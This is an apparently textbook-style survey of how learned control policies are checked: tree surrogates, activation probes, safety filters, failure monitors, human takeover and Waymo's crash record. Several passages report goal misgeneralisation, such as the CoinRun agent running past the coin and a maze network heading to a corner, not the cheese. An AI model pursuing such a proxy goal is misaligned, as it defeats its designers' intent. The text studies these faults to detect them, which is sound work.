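A decision tree chooses an action through a series of comparisons. A Racetrack tree might first compare the distance to the wall with three cells, then the speed with two, and end at "brake". Anyone can follow the comparisons behind a decision. Good trees are hard to train directly from rewards, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use a trained network as the teacher. Their algorithm, VIPER, adapts DAgger:

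1. Run the network and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network chooses there, and add these pairs to the dataset.
3. Draw a training sample from the dataset, picking each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), essentially the same best-to-worst gap that selects highlights of a game.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.
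5. Run the tree, record the states it reaches, and repeat from step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

Suppose a car's expected return on an empty stretch of road is between 90 and 92 whatever it does, while in front of a wall it is 90 if the car brakes and −50 if it accelerates. The states are weighted by these differences, 2 and 140, so the second is 70 times as likely to enter the sample. The fitted tree then uses most of its comparisons in states where a wrong action greatly reduces the return.

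Judging trees only by how often they agree with the teacher can favour the wrong one. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a row of cells in which the best policy walks left and, one step before the end, turns down to a large reward. A policy that always walks left differs from the best policy in only one cell but earns nothing, while one that always walks right differs almost everywhere but reaches a nearly equal reward at the other end.

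The trees they extracted vary enormously in size. A node is either a comparison or a final action:

| Task | Nodes | Tree's score | Network's score | Proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five states can shift before the action changes |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses, after a repair |
| Pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps in a linear model |
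| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | – |

Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. Verifying the smaller tree took less than three seconds for each of the five states, while Reluplex needed between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them on a neural network and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

### Deploying the tree or reading it as a stand-in

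The first attempt to prove the simplified Pong tree correct failed, although the tree had played perfectly in trials. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this counterexample by hand, found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and corrected it by adding one comparison at the top of the tree. A solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses, provided the ball keeps a minimum vertical speed.

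The original network did not fail in this case. Anyone who had studied the tree to learn about the network would have blamed the network for a fault that the imitation introduced. The proof also does not cover the network, which may have other faults that the tree lacks.

Engineers who deploy the tree have inspected the policy that will act. If they leave the network in charge and use the tree only as a surrogate for inspecting it, they will miss the network's behaviour wherever the two disagree. At ten decisions a second, a surrogate that matches 99.9 per cent of a policy's decisions still disagrees with it about 36 times an hour.

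Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows how a surrogate could hide goal misgeneralisation. They trained a network to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. A surrogate tree fitted to this network on the training mazes could test whether the cheese is above the mouse or whether the corner is, because the two are always in the same place there. If the tree tested for the cheese, a reader would wrongly conclude that the network was guiding the mouse to the cheese. If the same tree were deployed as the policy, it would not have this hidden fault, because it would respond to the cheese's position.

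Making a policy more readable can reduce its performance. The tree for the running robot scored about 4 per cent less than its network, and it is still hardly readable, with 9,757 nodes, of which 4,879 are possible endings. Even the Atari Pong tree has 385 possible endings. A person can follow any one of its decisions but needs software to check them all.

Trees also need inputs that mean something to the reader. The Atari Pong tree received positions and speeds that other software had extracted from the image. A driving policy that works from a camera would still need a network to detect pedestrians, and inspecting the tree would not show which pedestrians the network misses.

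Programmatic policies are short programs in a language that the designer chooses. They can be more compact than trees because they can contain formulas. For speed v and distance d, the Racetrack rule "brake if v(v − 1)/2 ≥ d" takes one line, whereas a tree that compares v and d separately needs a branch for each speed. But the designer has to supply suitable building blocks. Bastani and colleagues also report that networks outperformed an early programmatic method even at balancing a pole.

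### Trees for one situation

A surrogate can be much smaller if it only has to cover what may happen next. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) builds one by simulating a policy many times from its current state (2,000 times in one experiment). The first node is the policy's next action. The algorithm groups the resulting states by the action the policy would take in each and gives the most common actions their own branches. It assigns each remaining state to the branch whose action has the smallest penalty for that state. Each node shows the probability of reaching it and the reward expected from there.

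One such tree described a network that chose the order in which cities should start vaccinating during an epidemic. Mern and colleagues could see from the tree that the network gave priority to cities with more people still susceptible, where the vaccine would have time to work, rather than to the most heavily infected cities. When they used the trees in place of the network to make decisions, the trees scored 1.6 per cent worse on average. LIME, an established method that fits a simple linear formula around a single input, scored 23 per cent worse than the network.

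While one of these trees is in control, the policy can choose only actions on that tree's branches, so the reader knows every sequence of actions that could follow. This restriction reduces performance more when chance plays a larger part. In a grid world, there was no loss when moves always succeeded, but a loss of about 4 per cent when one move in ten was random. The method is better suited to slow decisions that a person approves in advance, such as a vaccination plan, than to fast ones such as steering.

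*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty et al., 2026) applies decision trees to the shield that blocks a policy's unsafe actions. A top-level tree sorts states into four groups: safe (every action is acceptable), critical (only some are), dangerous (none is) and unsafe (the violation has already happened). Below it, a second tree gives the actions the shield allows, and a third traces what could follow a blocked action. For a simulated three-lane highway, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries. A single tree needed 555 nodes to represent it, while the top-level tree needed 57 and the second-level trees averaged about 45.

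The top-level tree classifies every state in the model correctly, whereas a surrogate can miss some. But it describes only the shield, so a reader learns what the car can't do without learning which of the permitted actions the network will choose. In CoinRun, a shielded agent could stay safe and still run past the coin. Rieder and colleagues also measure readability by counting nodes, and they leave a user study to future work.

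### Maps of recorded behaviour

An expert can also examine what a policy does without looking at its structure. Research groups in Saarbrücken and Dresden have built several tools for this, all based on Racetrack. *TraceVis* shows the results of deep statistical model checking on a three-dimensional map. The colour and height of each cell give the probability that a car starting there at a chosen speed will crash, and boxes along the walls mark where the crashes happen. The user can also view individual runs, grouped by outcome or route.

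*Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, by Groß, Klauck and colleagues, also shows the scores that the network gives to each action. A small symbol in each cell of the track displays either the chosen acceleration or the scores of all nine options, and users can stack the symbols of several networks to compare them. In one case, this comparison showed that the network saved at the end of training was worse than one saved 70 per cent of the way through. From several positions, the final network left the car standing still.

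On another map, a network drove to a goal line in the upper left even from places where other goals were closer. Groß and colleagues attribute this to the network having found that goal first during training. The fault resembles the one in CoinRun, but here it was visible without changing the track, because the tool displayed the network's choices from positions all over the map.

Twenty people who knew about neural networks and action policies tried the tool. They answered 84 per cent of multiple-choice questions about individual policies correctly. When they had to find regions where further training had made a policy worse, 95 per cent of their answers were right. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how well they would have done with a simpler display.

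A display can also hide a fault. In these experiments, the true expected reward could never be below −100, but some networks predicted values below −1,500. The tool normally cuts the scores off at −100 to keep the symbols readable, so users see these impossible estimates only if they switch to the full range.

In 2025, Gros, Groß and colleagues included a comparison group when they tested a newer tool, described in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*. They added traffic, ice, sand and broken road to Racetrack. Traffic creates far too many states to draw, so the tool uses recorded runs. It marks a state as critical if a crash will happen within three steps unless one of the cars changes its velocity. Coloured rings on the map show how many critical states occurred at each position.

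Half of the 68 students in the study used the full tool. The others saw the runs without the overview, the velocities, the chosen actions or the critical-state markings. The students first had 20 minutes to classify given situations, for instance as an avoidable or an unavoidable accident. Those with the full tool did better on most questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They then had 30 minutes to find an example of each of seven kinds of situation. The group with the full tool gave about 15 per cent more correct answers and correctly explained 90 per cent of them, a 22 per cent improvement on the other group. These differences were significant at the 99 per cent level.

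The clearest benefit was therefore in finding situations worth studying. Some of that benefit may have come from very simple features, since the comparison group had to work out the car's velocity from its previous position. In addition, the participants were students, while the intended users are experts who certify policies.

In recorded runs of CoinRun's original levels, the character goes straight to the coin, so an expert would have little reason to suspect a fault, even with an excellent display. The tool for plain Racetrack avoids part of this problem by covering every position and a range of speeds, but it can't cover tracks that haven't been drawn yet.

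### Looking inside the network

Researchers mainly use two techniques to study a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations, such as the coin's position. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In an intervention, the researcher tests whether the network uses the information by altering the activations and checking whether the policy's action changes.

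A probe can be ambiguous in the same way as the training levels. If the coin is always beside the end wall, a probe that seems to detect the coin may be detecting the wall. To tell which, the probe's data must include levels where the two are apart, so someone again has to think of moving the coin.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues intervened on a mouse-and-cheese maze network. They identified eleven channels, or groups of units, that tracked the cheese's location, and modifying these channels partly controlled where the mouse went. They concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context. "It goes to the corner" was therefore too simple a description, although tests with the cheese moved had been enough to expose the fault.

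The evidence for learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network with no built-in planning procedure. Probes of its activations could predict the routes that the player and the boxes would later take. The researchers could also steer the agent along a different route by changing the activations to represent it. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because it shows that the represented plan influences the agent's moves. The study covered one type of network in a game with a small, fully visible board.

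Similar work has begun on vision-language-action models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) identifies patterns of activation associated with ideas such as speed and direction. Strengthening these patterns changed the movements of a simulated robot and a physical arm. An engineer who can make an arm move faster this way has found one influence on its speed, but there may be many others, and a safety claim would have to account for them too.

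An inspector can also examine the wrong part of a network. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward to guide training. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a location. Anyone who judged the agent by the critic's estimates would have misunderstood the actor's behaviour. The Racetrack networks don't have this problem because the displayed scores directly determine the action.

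*Co-activation Graph Analysis Of Safety-verified And Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) combines the study of activations with model checking. The model checker determines whether the policy behaves unsafely in a model of its environment, and the activation patterns then give some insight into how the network makes its decisions. This separation is sensible because the safety claim doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the neurons.

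### Too many decisions to read

Computers can produce material for inspection much faster than people can study it. Groß and colleagues' tool took 3.2 seconds to evaluate ten networks on a maze map, with 121 velocities in each free cell. This produced about 733,000 symbols, which would take a person more than eight days without a break to view at one second each. In practice, experts select regions they already consider difficult, such as narrow passages and sharp corners, so they can miss a fault on an easy stretch.

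Inspection has to finish before the policy starts work, because nobody can read a tree within a control period. Rieder and colleagues designed their more detailed trees for use at run time, but computing one for the highway took between 1.3 and 17.4 seconds. Such a tree can help someone understand a blocked action afterwards, or engineers could prepare it in advance.

As with proofs and trials, the findings apply only to the version that the expert inspected.

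## Checks and fallbacks while the policy is running

A safety filter sits between the policy and the machine, checks each action the policy proposes, and replaces any it cannot accept. As long as the filter works and has a safe replacement available, the machine stays safe even if the policy proposes something absurd. Engineers then have to show that a small program is trustworthy instead of a large network. Proofs, trials and inspections of a policy no longer apply once developers retrain it, but the filter's guarantee can still hold because it doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions.

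### The Simplex architecture

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the Simplex architecture, a design of this kind that was then 20 years old. The architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified (here, the learned policy) with a simple safety controller that engineers have verified. A decision module, also verified, chooses which of them controls the machine. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The learner can drive badly without causing a crash, provided the instructor is competent and takes over in time.

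*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports that some engineers see this as a way to certify advanced controllers that they cannot verify to current standards. The safety controller doesn't have to do the policy's job. For example, a delivery robot's policy may steer it through a crowd, while its safety controller can only stop it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a separation of capability from authority, in which the policy supplies the skill but controls the machine only while the decision module permits it.

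The decision module has to switch to the safety controller before the system violates a safety constraint. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and recoverable if the safety controller could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. If a car is one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything yet, but not recoverable because it can't stop in time.

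The module also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If it did so as soon as the danger had passed, the policy might speed up at once, and the two controllers could alternate several times a second. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module therefore waits for a "dwell time" long enough for the safety controller to stabilise the system.

### A braking example

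Suppose a car travels at v = 20 metres per second, and its safety controller can only brake in a straight line, at b = 5 metres per second squared. Checking an action and switching to the brakes takes a time δ, during which the car keeps its speed. To stop, it needs a distance of

vδ + v²/(2b).

The second term is 40 metres. The first term adds 2 metres if δ is 0.1 seconds and 10 metres if δ is 0.5 seconds.

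The filter accepts an action only if the car could still stop afterwards. Suppose the filter checks ten times a second, δ is 0.1 seconds, the car needs 42 metres to stop, and a stationary lorry is 44.5 metres ahead. The policy proposes to keep the car's speed constant. That would leave 42.5 metres after a tenth of a second, so the filter accepts. At the next check, the same proposal would leave only 40.5 metres, so the filter rejects it and applies the brakes. The car stops half a metre from the lorry.

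If a check is slow, designers have to accept lower performance to keep the system safe. In fog that limits the view to 42 metres, a car with a delay of 0.1 seconds can safely drive at 20 metres per second, but with a delay of 0.5 seconds it has to slow down to about 18.1. If the designers assumed 0.1 seconds but the real delay is 0.5, the car still drives at 20, which is no longer safe. When a stationary lorry comes into view 42 metres ahead, the car covers 10 metres before the brakes engage and hits the lorry at about 8.9 metres per second (32 kilometres per hour).

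### Shields, barriers and backup plans

A shield is a safety filter computed from a finite model. To build one, a program marks every state that violates the specification. It then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. The program computes these actions in advance, so the shield only has to look them up in a table while the policy runs.

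When random outcomes make complete safety impossible, a shield can limit the probability of failure. On the slippery version of Racetrack, a car moving at three cells per step with six free cells ahead has about a 14 per cent chance of crashing if it brakes now, and about 49 per cent if it waits one step. A shield with a limit of 15 per cent would therefore block every action except braking.

A barrier filter works with continuous quantities and can make smaller corrections. Let h be the car's spare distance, meaning the distance to the lorry minus the distance it needs to stop. (This is a barrier certificate with its sign reversed.) At each step, the filter picks the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

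h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With the lorry 62 metres ahead, the car has 20 metres to spare. If γ is 0.05, it may use up only one of them in the next tenth of a second. Keeping its speed would use two, so the filter brakes gently, at about 2.4 metres per second squared. If γ is 1, the car can keep its speed until it has no distance to spare, and then has to brake at full force.

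A predictive filter searches for a backup plan that begins with the policy's action and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. If it finds one, it lets the action through unchanged. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as possible to allow such a plan. This method doesn't need a formula for the spare distance.

Schoellig and colleagues explain that these filters differ mainly in when they do the computing. Reachability methods calculate the largest safe set in advance on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, the grid has 100 million cells for four variables and a trillion for six. A barrier function takes less computation to obtain, but it is difficult to construct for nonlinear systems and usually covers only part of the true safe set. Both are quick to use once they exist. A predictive filter avoids most of the advance work but has to solve a planning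 problem before the deadline at every step.

### When the check itself is late

The usual analysis of barrier filters assumes that the computer solves the optimisation problem instantly. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, point out that an action can become unsafe while the computer is still calculating it. Their filter starts each calculation early enough to leave a margin and keeps applying the previous action until a set time. If the solution arrives sooner, the filter stores it until then. This makes the delay constant, so their proof can account for it. The proof covers linear systems, and they demonstrated the filter in a simulated spacecraft approach.

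*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) proposes translating a safety certificate into a time limit. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with 20 metres to spare has one second before it must start braking. A planner that needs 0.6 seconds can safely begin a new calculation, but if it needs 1.2 seconds, the system should go straight to its fallback.

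The average computing time is a poor basis for such limits because rare delays barely change it. Suppose a check takes 0.1 seconds almost every time but 0.5 seconds once in 10,000. The average is 0.10004 seconds. At ten checks a second, a slow one occurs about every 17 minutes, and the car may need to brake at that moment. Slow checks may even be more common in emergencies, if a crowded scene takes longer to analyse.

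*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off in Simplex designs between reducing run-time computation and avoiding caution that limits performance. Some designs calculate their switching conditions beforehand, which leaves less to compute before the deadline, while others carry out the safety proof during operation.

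If engineers cannot prove a limit on how long a check takes, they can impose one. For instance, a timer could start the brakes whenever a check has not finished after 0.1 seconds. In the example, this would restore the guarantee but cause a needless jolt every 17 minutes. A better solution is to have a safe plan ready before the check begins. Wan and colleagues describe a method called reachability-based trajectory design, in which every approved plan ends with the robot braking to a stop. If no new plan passes the check, the robot finishes the previous one and stops. It could do the same when a check finishes late, so a late check would delay the robot without making it less safe.

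Such arrangements also need the checking software to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex guarantees safety only if the safety controller and decision module execute correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with other programs, the protection is lost when that operating system crashes.

Filters that contain large networks can be far too slow for real-time use. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes one that follows verbal safety instructions and took more than four times its budget of 50 milliseconds per step. The simulator paused while the filter ran, so the delay did not affect the reported success rates, but it could affect success on a real robot. A faster mode skips the search for an action close to the policy's own and executes the filter's safe action directly, which reduces task performance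 somewhat.

### Monitors that predict failure

Filters need a specification that a program can evaluate. Engineers can express "able to stop before the lorry" as an inequality, but not "holding the cup securely enough to reach the shelf". For requirements like the second, they train a monitor, a program that estimates during a run whether the policy is failing or has met an unfamiliar situation. A monitor only produces an alarm, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that an alarm cannot prevent a failure unless some component is allowed to intervene.

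*No Free Checker*, a survey by Wan and colleagues, compares roughly 150 methods by availability and credibility. Availability is how early and often a method gives verdicts and how few resources it needs. Credibility is how much one can infer about the task from a good score. The survey finds that credibility tends to fall as availability rises. A person who watches the whole run gives a credible verdict, but this takes a lot of time and the verdict often comes too late. Signals from inside the policy are available at every step with almost no extra computation, but they measure whether the situation resembles the network's training data, so a failure that also resembles that data can score well. The survey compared families of methods and did not test all 150 on the same task, so individual methods may do better than this pattern suggests.

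Such a monitor can need very little computation. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear formula that estimates how much of the task remains from the activations of a vision-language-action model. The formula is trained only on successful runs, in which the remaining share falls steadily from 1 to 0. If successful runs last 20 seconds on average, the probe should read about 0.5 after ten seconds. A reading of 0.8 at that point means the robot is well behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm once the gap between the actual and expected readings exceeds a threshold. A harmless delay would also trigger the alarm, while a robot that quickly does the wrong thing might not.

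A common measure of such monitors is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues report 0.788 for their probes in simulation and 0.78 on real robots. They also tested earlier monitors on six simulated tasks, and then trained them on three of the tasks and tested them on the other three:

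| Monitor | What it examines | Time per check | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (simpler version) | Activations, trained with labelled failures | 0.12 ms | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| FAIL-Detect, activations | Activations, trained on successes | 0.17 ms | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FAIL-Detect, images | Camera images | 7.3 ms | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| FIPER, novelty | Camera images | 0.25 ms | 0.87 | 0.66 |
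| FIPER, uncertainty | Predicted actions | 1.1 ms | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Three of the monitors became much less accurate on unseen tasks. They measure how unusual a situation is, and a new task is unusual even when the robot performs it well. SAFE stayed accurate and was also the fastest in this group, but it needed 300 failed runs for training. It sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which limits false alarms only on tasks like those used to set the threshold.

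Different signals also suit different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals. One works well when a robot in an unfamiliar situation makes rapid, jerky movements. The other tends to detect more failures when the policy keeps repeating the same attempt or makes a default movement that doesn't fit the scene. Neither signal alone was reliable across all tasks, but the combination was.

Some policies predict what the camera will record as well as what to do, so a monitor can compare the predicted images with the real ones. In *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot plans up to 64 actions at a time. As it acts, a small network makes this comparison and decides whether the rest of the plan is still usable. Each check takes 15 milliseconds, while a rival method that runs the whole model again takes 1.9 seconds. On six real tasks, the robot succeeded in 75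 per cent of runs with these checks, compared with 62 per cent when it always finished its plan. It took about two seconds longer per task.

Wang and colleagues also examined matching simulated runs that had no check. Of these, 77.8 per cent failed where the monitor would have advised replanning, compared with 31.6 per cent where it would have advised continuing. The monitor therefore helps predict failure (AUROC 0.786), but a robot that fails in nearly a third of the runs its monitor would let continue is far from safe.

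A checker can also choose between actions instead of raising alarms. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, had a policy generate two candidate movements and trained a small network to pick the one more likely to lead to success. This raised the median time per query from 681 to 718 milliseconds. Two large general-purpose models given the same job took 7.4 and 27.7 seconds and achieved no higher success rate. On a real robot arm, success over 150 trials rose from 44.7 to 67.3 per cent. The checker isn't a safety filter, because it always executes one of the two movements, even if both are bad. Since it never raises an alarm, Hsieh and colleagues give no false-alarm rate.

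### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails in one run in 1,000, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs. In 100,000 runs, the monitor will detect 95 of the 100 failures and raise false alarms in 4,995 of the 99,900 successful runs. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or under 2 per cent, are real.

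For half of the alarms to be real, the developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent. They also need to measure this rate per run, because a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per check, used 100 times in a run, would raise a false alarm in up to 10 per cent of successful runs. As the policy improves, the false-alarm rate has to fall further, because there are fewer real failures to detect.

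Whether false alarms matter depends on what the system does in response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied robots that stop and start the task again. Stopping a failing run early saves time, but stopping a successful one wastes a reset and a new attempt. In simplified form, the monitor is worth having if

false-alarm rate < (share of runs that fail × time saved) / (share that succeed × time lost).

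If one run in eight fails, an immediate alarm saves 20 seconds and a false alarm wastes 100, a monitor must raise false alarms in fewer than 2.9 per cent of successful runs to save time overall. In simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, this limit was only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent even for an ideal monitor that recognised every failure at once. A real monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent made the work slower than having no monitor. The real monitors passed on conventional accuracy and timing measures in 61 of 75 comparisons. When the researchers compared the time lost by acting on the alarms with the time lost by never intervening, no monitor passed in any of 15 comparisons.

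They also examined whether an alarm could have prevented the failures. Starting from many saved points in each failed run, they let the simulated robot continue with small random disturbances. They found a point from which it had at least an even chance of success, by a cautious estimate, in only 14 of 66 failures. When the robot could also perform a scripted recovery (freeze, sometimes lower and open the gripper, then back away), that number rose to 34. For the other 32, no alarm would have helped without a better recovery. In some other conditions, the same script made success less likely.

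This calculation counts only time. If a failure can injure someone, stopping it is worth far more than 20 seconds, and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent may be well worth accepting. The calculation still shows why designers should choose a monitor together with the response it triggers. If the response is gentle, such as slowing down or replanning, a false alarm does little harm. Wang and colleagues' robot could benefit from an imperfect monitor because a false alarm only added some planning time.

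### People as the fallback

Many systems rely on a person to take over when the policy fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this is hard for people. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and deal with whatever it cannot handle. Even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Manual skills also fade without practice, yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal.

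Bainbridge also noted that if a computer makes the decisions because it is faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check in real time whether those decisions are right. This problem applies directly to real-time policies.

In a driving simulator experiment, drivers who were asked to resume control when there was no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*). At 20 metres per second, a car travels 38 metres in the shorter time and 514 metres in the longer one before it begins to brake. As with computing time, a design based on the average driver would not give slower drivers enough time.

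In *Take Over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. Frequent false alarms would probably make responses even worse, because if 98 of every 100 alarms are false, an operator has good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

A person is a much better fallback when the machine can first make itself safe. A delivery robot can stop at the kerb and wait for a remote operator, who then has minutes to understand the problem. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot requests help when its situation looks unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, up to a limit on how often it can do so. The person's corrections then become training data. In both cases, the person helps complete the task, and safety doesn't depend on how quickly they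 react. An aircraft can't stop and wait, so its automatic fallback has to keep it safe for as long as the pilot might need to respond.

### Objections to safety filters

A filter depends on a model, just as a proof does. The braking filter assumes that the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and that its sensors have detected the lorry. On ice, where braking might reach only 2 metres per second squared, the car would need 100 metres to stop instead of 40. Defenders can reply that the filter's model is much simpler than a model of driving. It needs only a few limits, such as the weakest braking and the longest delay, which engineers can measure and set cautiously. But if the filter always assumed ice, the car would have to keep 100 metres of clear road ahead even when the road was dry.

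This reply is weaker for filters whose models are learned. Wan and colleagues describe a filter that uses a neural network in place of an exact barrier function. The guarantee holds only if someone separately verifies the network, and the experiments did not include verification. Such a filter may still prevent many failures, but the evidence for that comes from trials.

There may also be no safe action left. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of the car in the example, the filter can't stop the car in time. It should then choose the least harmful action, which its designers need to define in advance. It is better to avoid such situations. Wan and colleagues describe planners that follow a trajectory only while they can switch to a second one that leads to a lasting safe state. Other planners calculate every position that a nearby person could reach in the next moments. But a car that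 allowed for any pedestrian on the pavement stepping out at any moment would have to drive very slowly on every street. Designers therefore have to assume some limit on what other people will do, and the safety guarantee holds only while that assumption is correct.

Frequent interventions can keep a robot from finishing its task, for example if its arm freezes whenever someone walks past. The policy may also perform worse after each intervention, because the filter has put the robot in a situation missing from the training data. Training the policy with the filter in place helps with both problems. In simulations that Wan and colleagues describe, an arm learned to work beside a person while a safety layer stopped it whenever necessary. Collisions no longer cut the training runs short, and the resulting policy was better.

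Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, found a similar benefit with policies that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. A simple backup controller takes over if a prediction one step ahead crosses a limit. Their best policy for balancing a pole on a cart waited about 0.3 seconds between decisions and triggered the backup only 0.04 per cent of the time. Without this safety layer, policies had to act more often and kept the machines less steady. In a simulated drone with 12 state variables, the policy never triggered the backup, but the backup's mathematical guarantee does not hold for that drone, so this result shows only that the policy did well in the simulated runs.

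A filter can lead people to trust the whole system too much, even though it covers only the violations in its specification. Passengers who hear that their car has a "verified safety system" may not realise that the proof covers stationary obstacles but not cyclists. Developers can also become careless about the policy because they have a filter. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours and the filter misses one in 100 of them, so the system fails once in 100,000 hours. If the next policy proposes a dangerous action every hour, the same filter lets one through every 100 hours.

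A filter that checks a policy's actions can record every one it rejects, so developers can see how often the policy needs correcting and whether an update has made it worse. They can also limit how often the filter may intervene and withdraw a policy that exceeds the limit, even if no accident has happened. The record doesn't include dangerous actions that the filter missed, so developers still have to test the policy without the filter, in a simulator where its mistakes can do no harm.

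## Operating records and the decision to approve a policy

An operating record comes from actual use, which trials may not resemble. Its main limitation is the time it takes to build up. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. It compared them with human drivers, who had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises the result: by the 3/n rule, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide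 enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the public starts using the cars.

### The record of driverless taxis

By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in that calculation. The match is of limited use because the calculation assumes a single unchanged driver and no deaths. Waymo has repeatedly updated its software, and its main comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together.

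Comparisons of injury crashes need far less driving, because injuries are much more common than deaths. On the same kinds of streets, human drivers have an injury crash 3.77 times per million miles, so about 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo publishes these figures:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
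| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. Even with so few crashes, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, less than a sixth of the human rate. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and most of the remaining doubt is about the human benchmark.

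Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police reports and mileage data for passenger cars in the same counties, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used benchmarks of this kind in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. People don't report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower.

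Deciding which human drivers to compare Waymo's cars with is harder. The benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers and people in old cars. An alert, sober driver in a new car would be a stricter standard, but Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate that driver's crash rate. The mileage data are also annual averages, so the benchmark can't account for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

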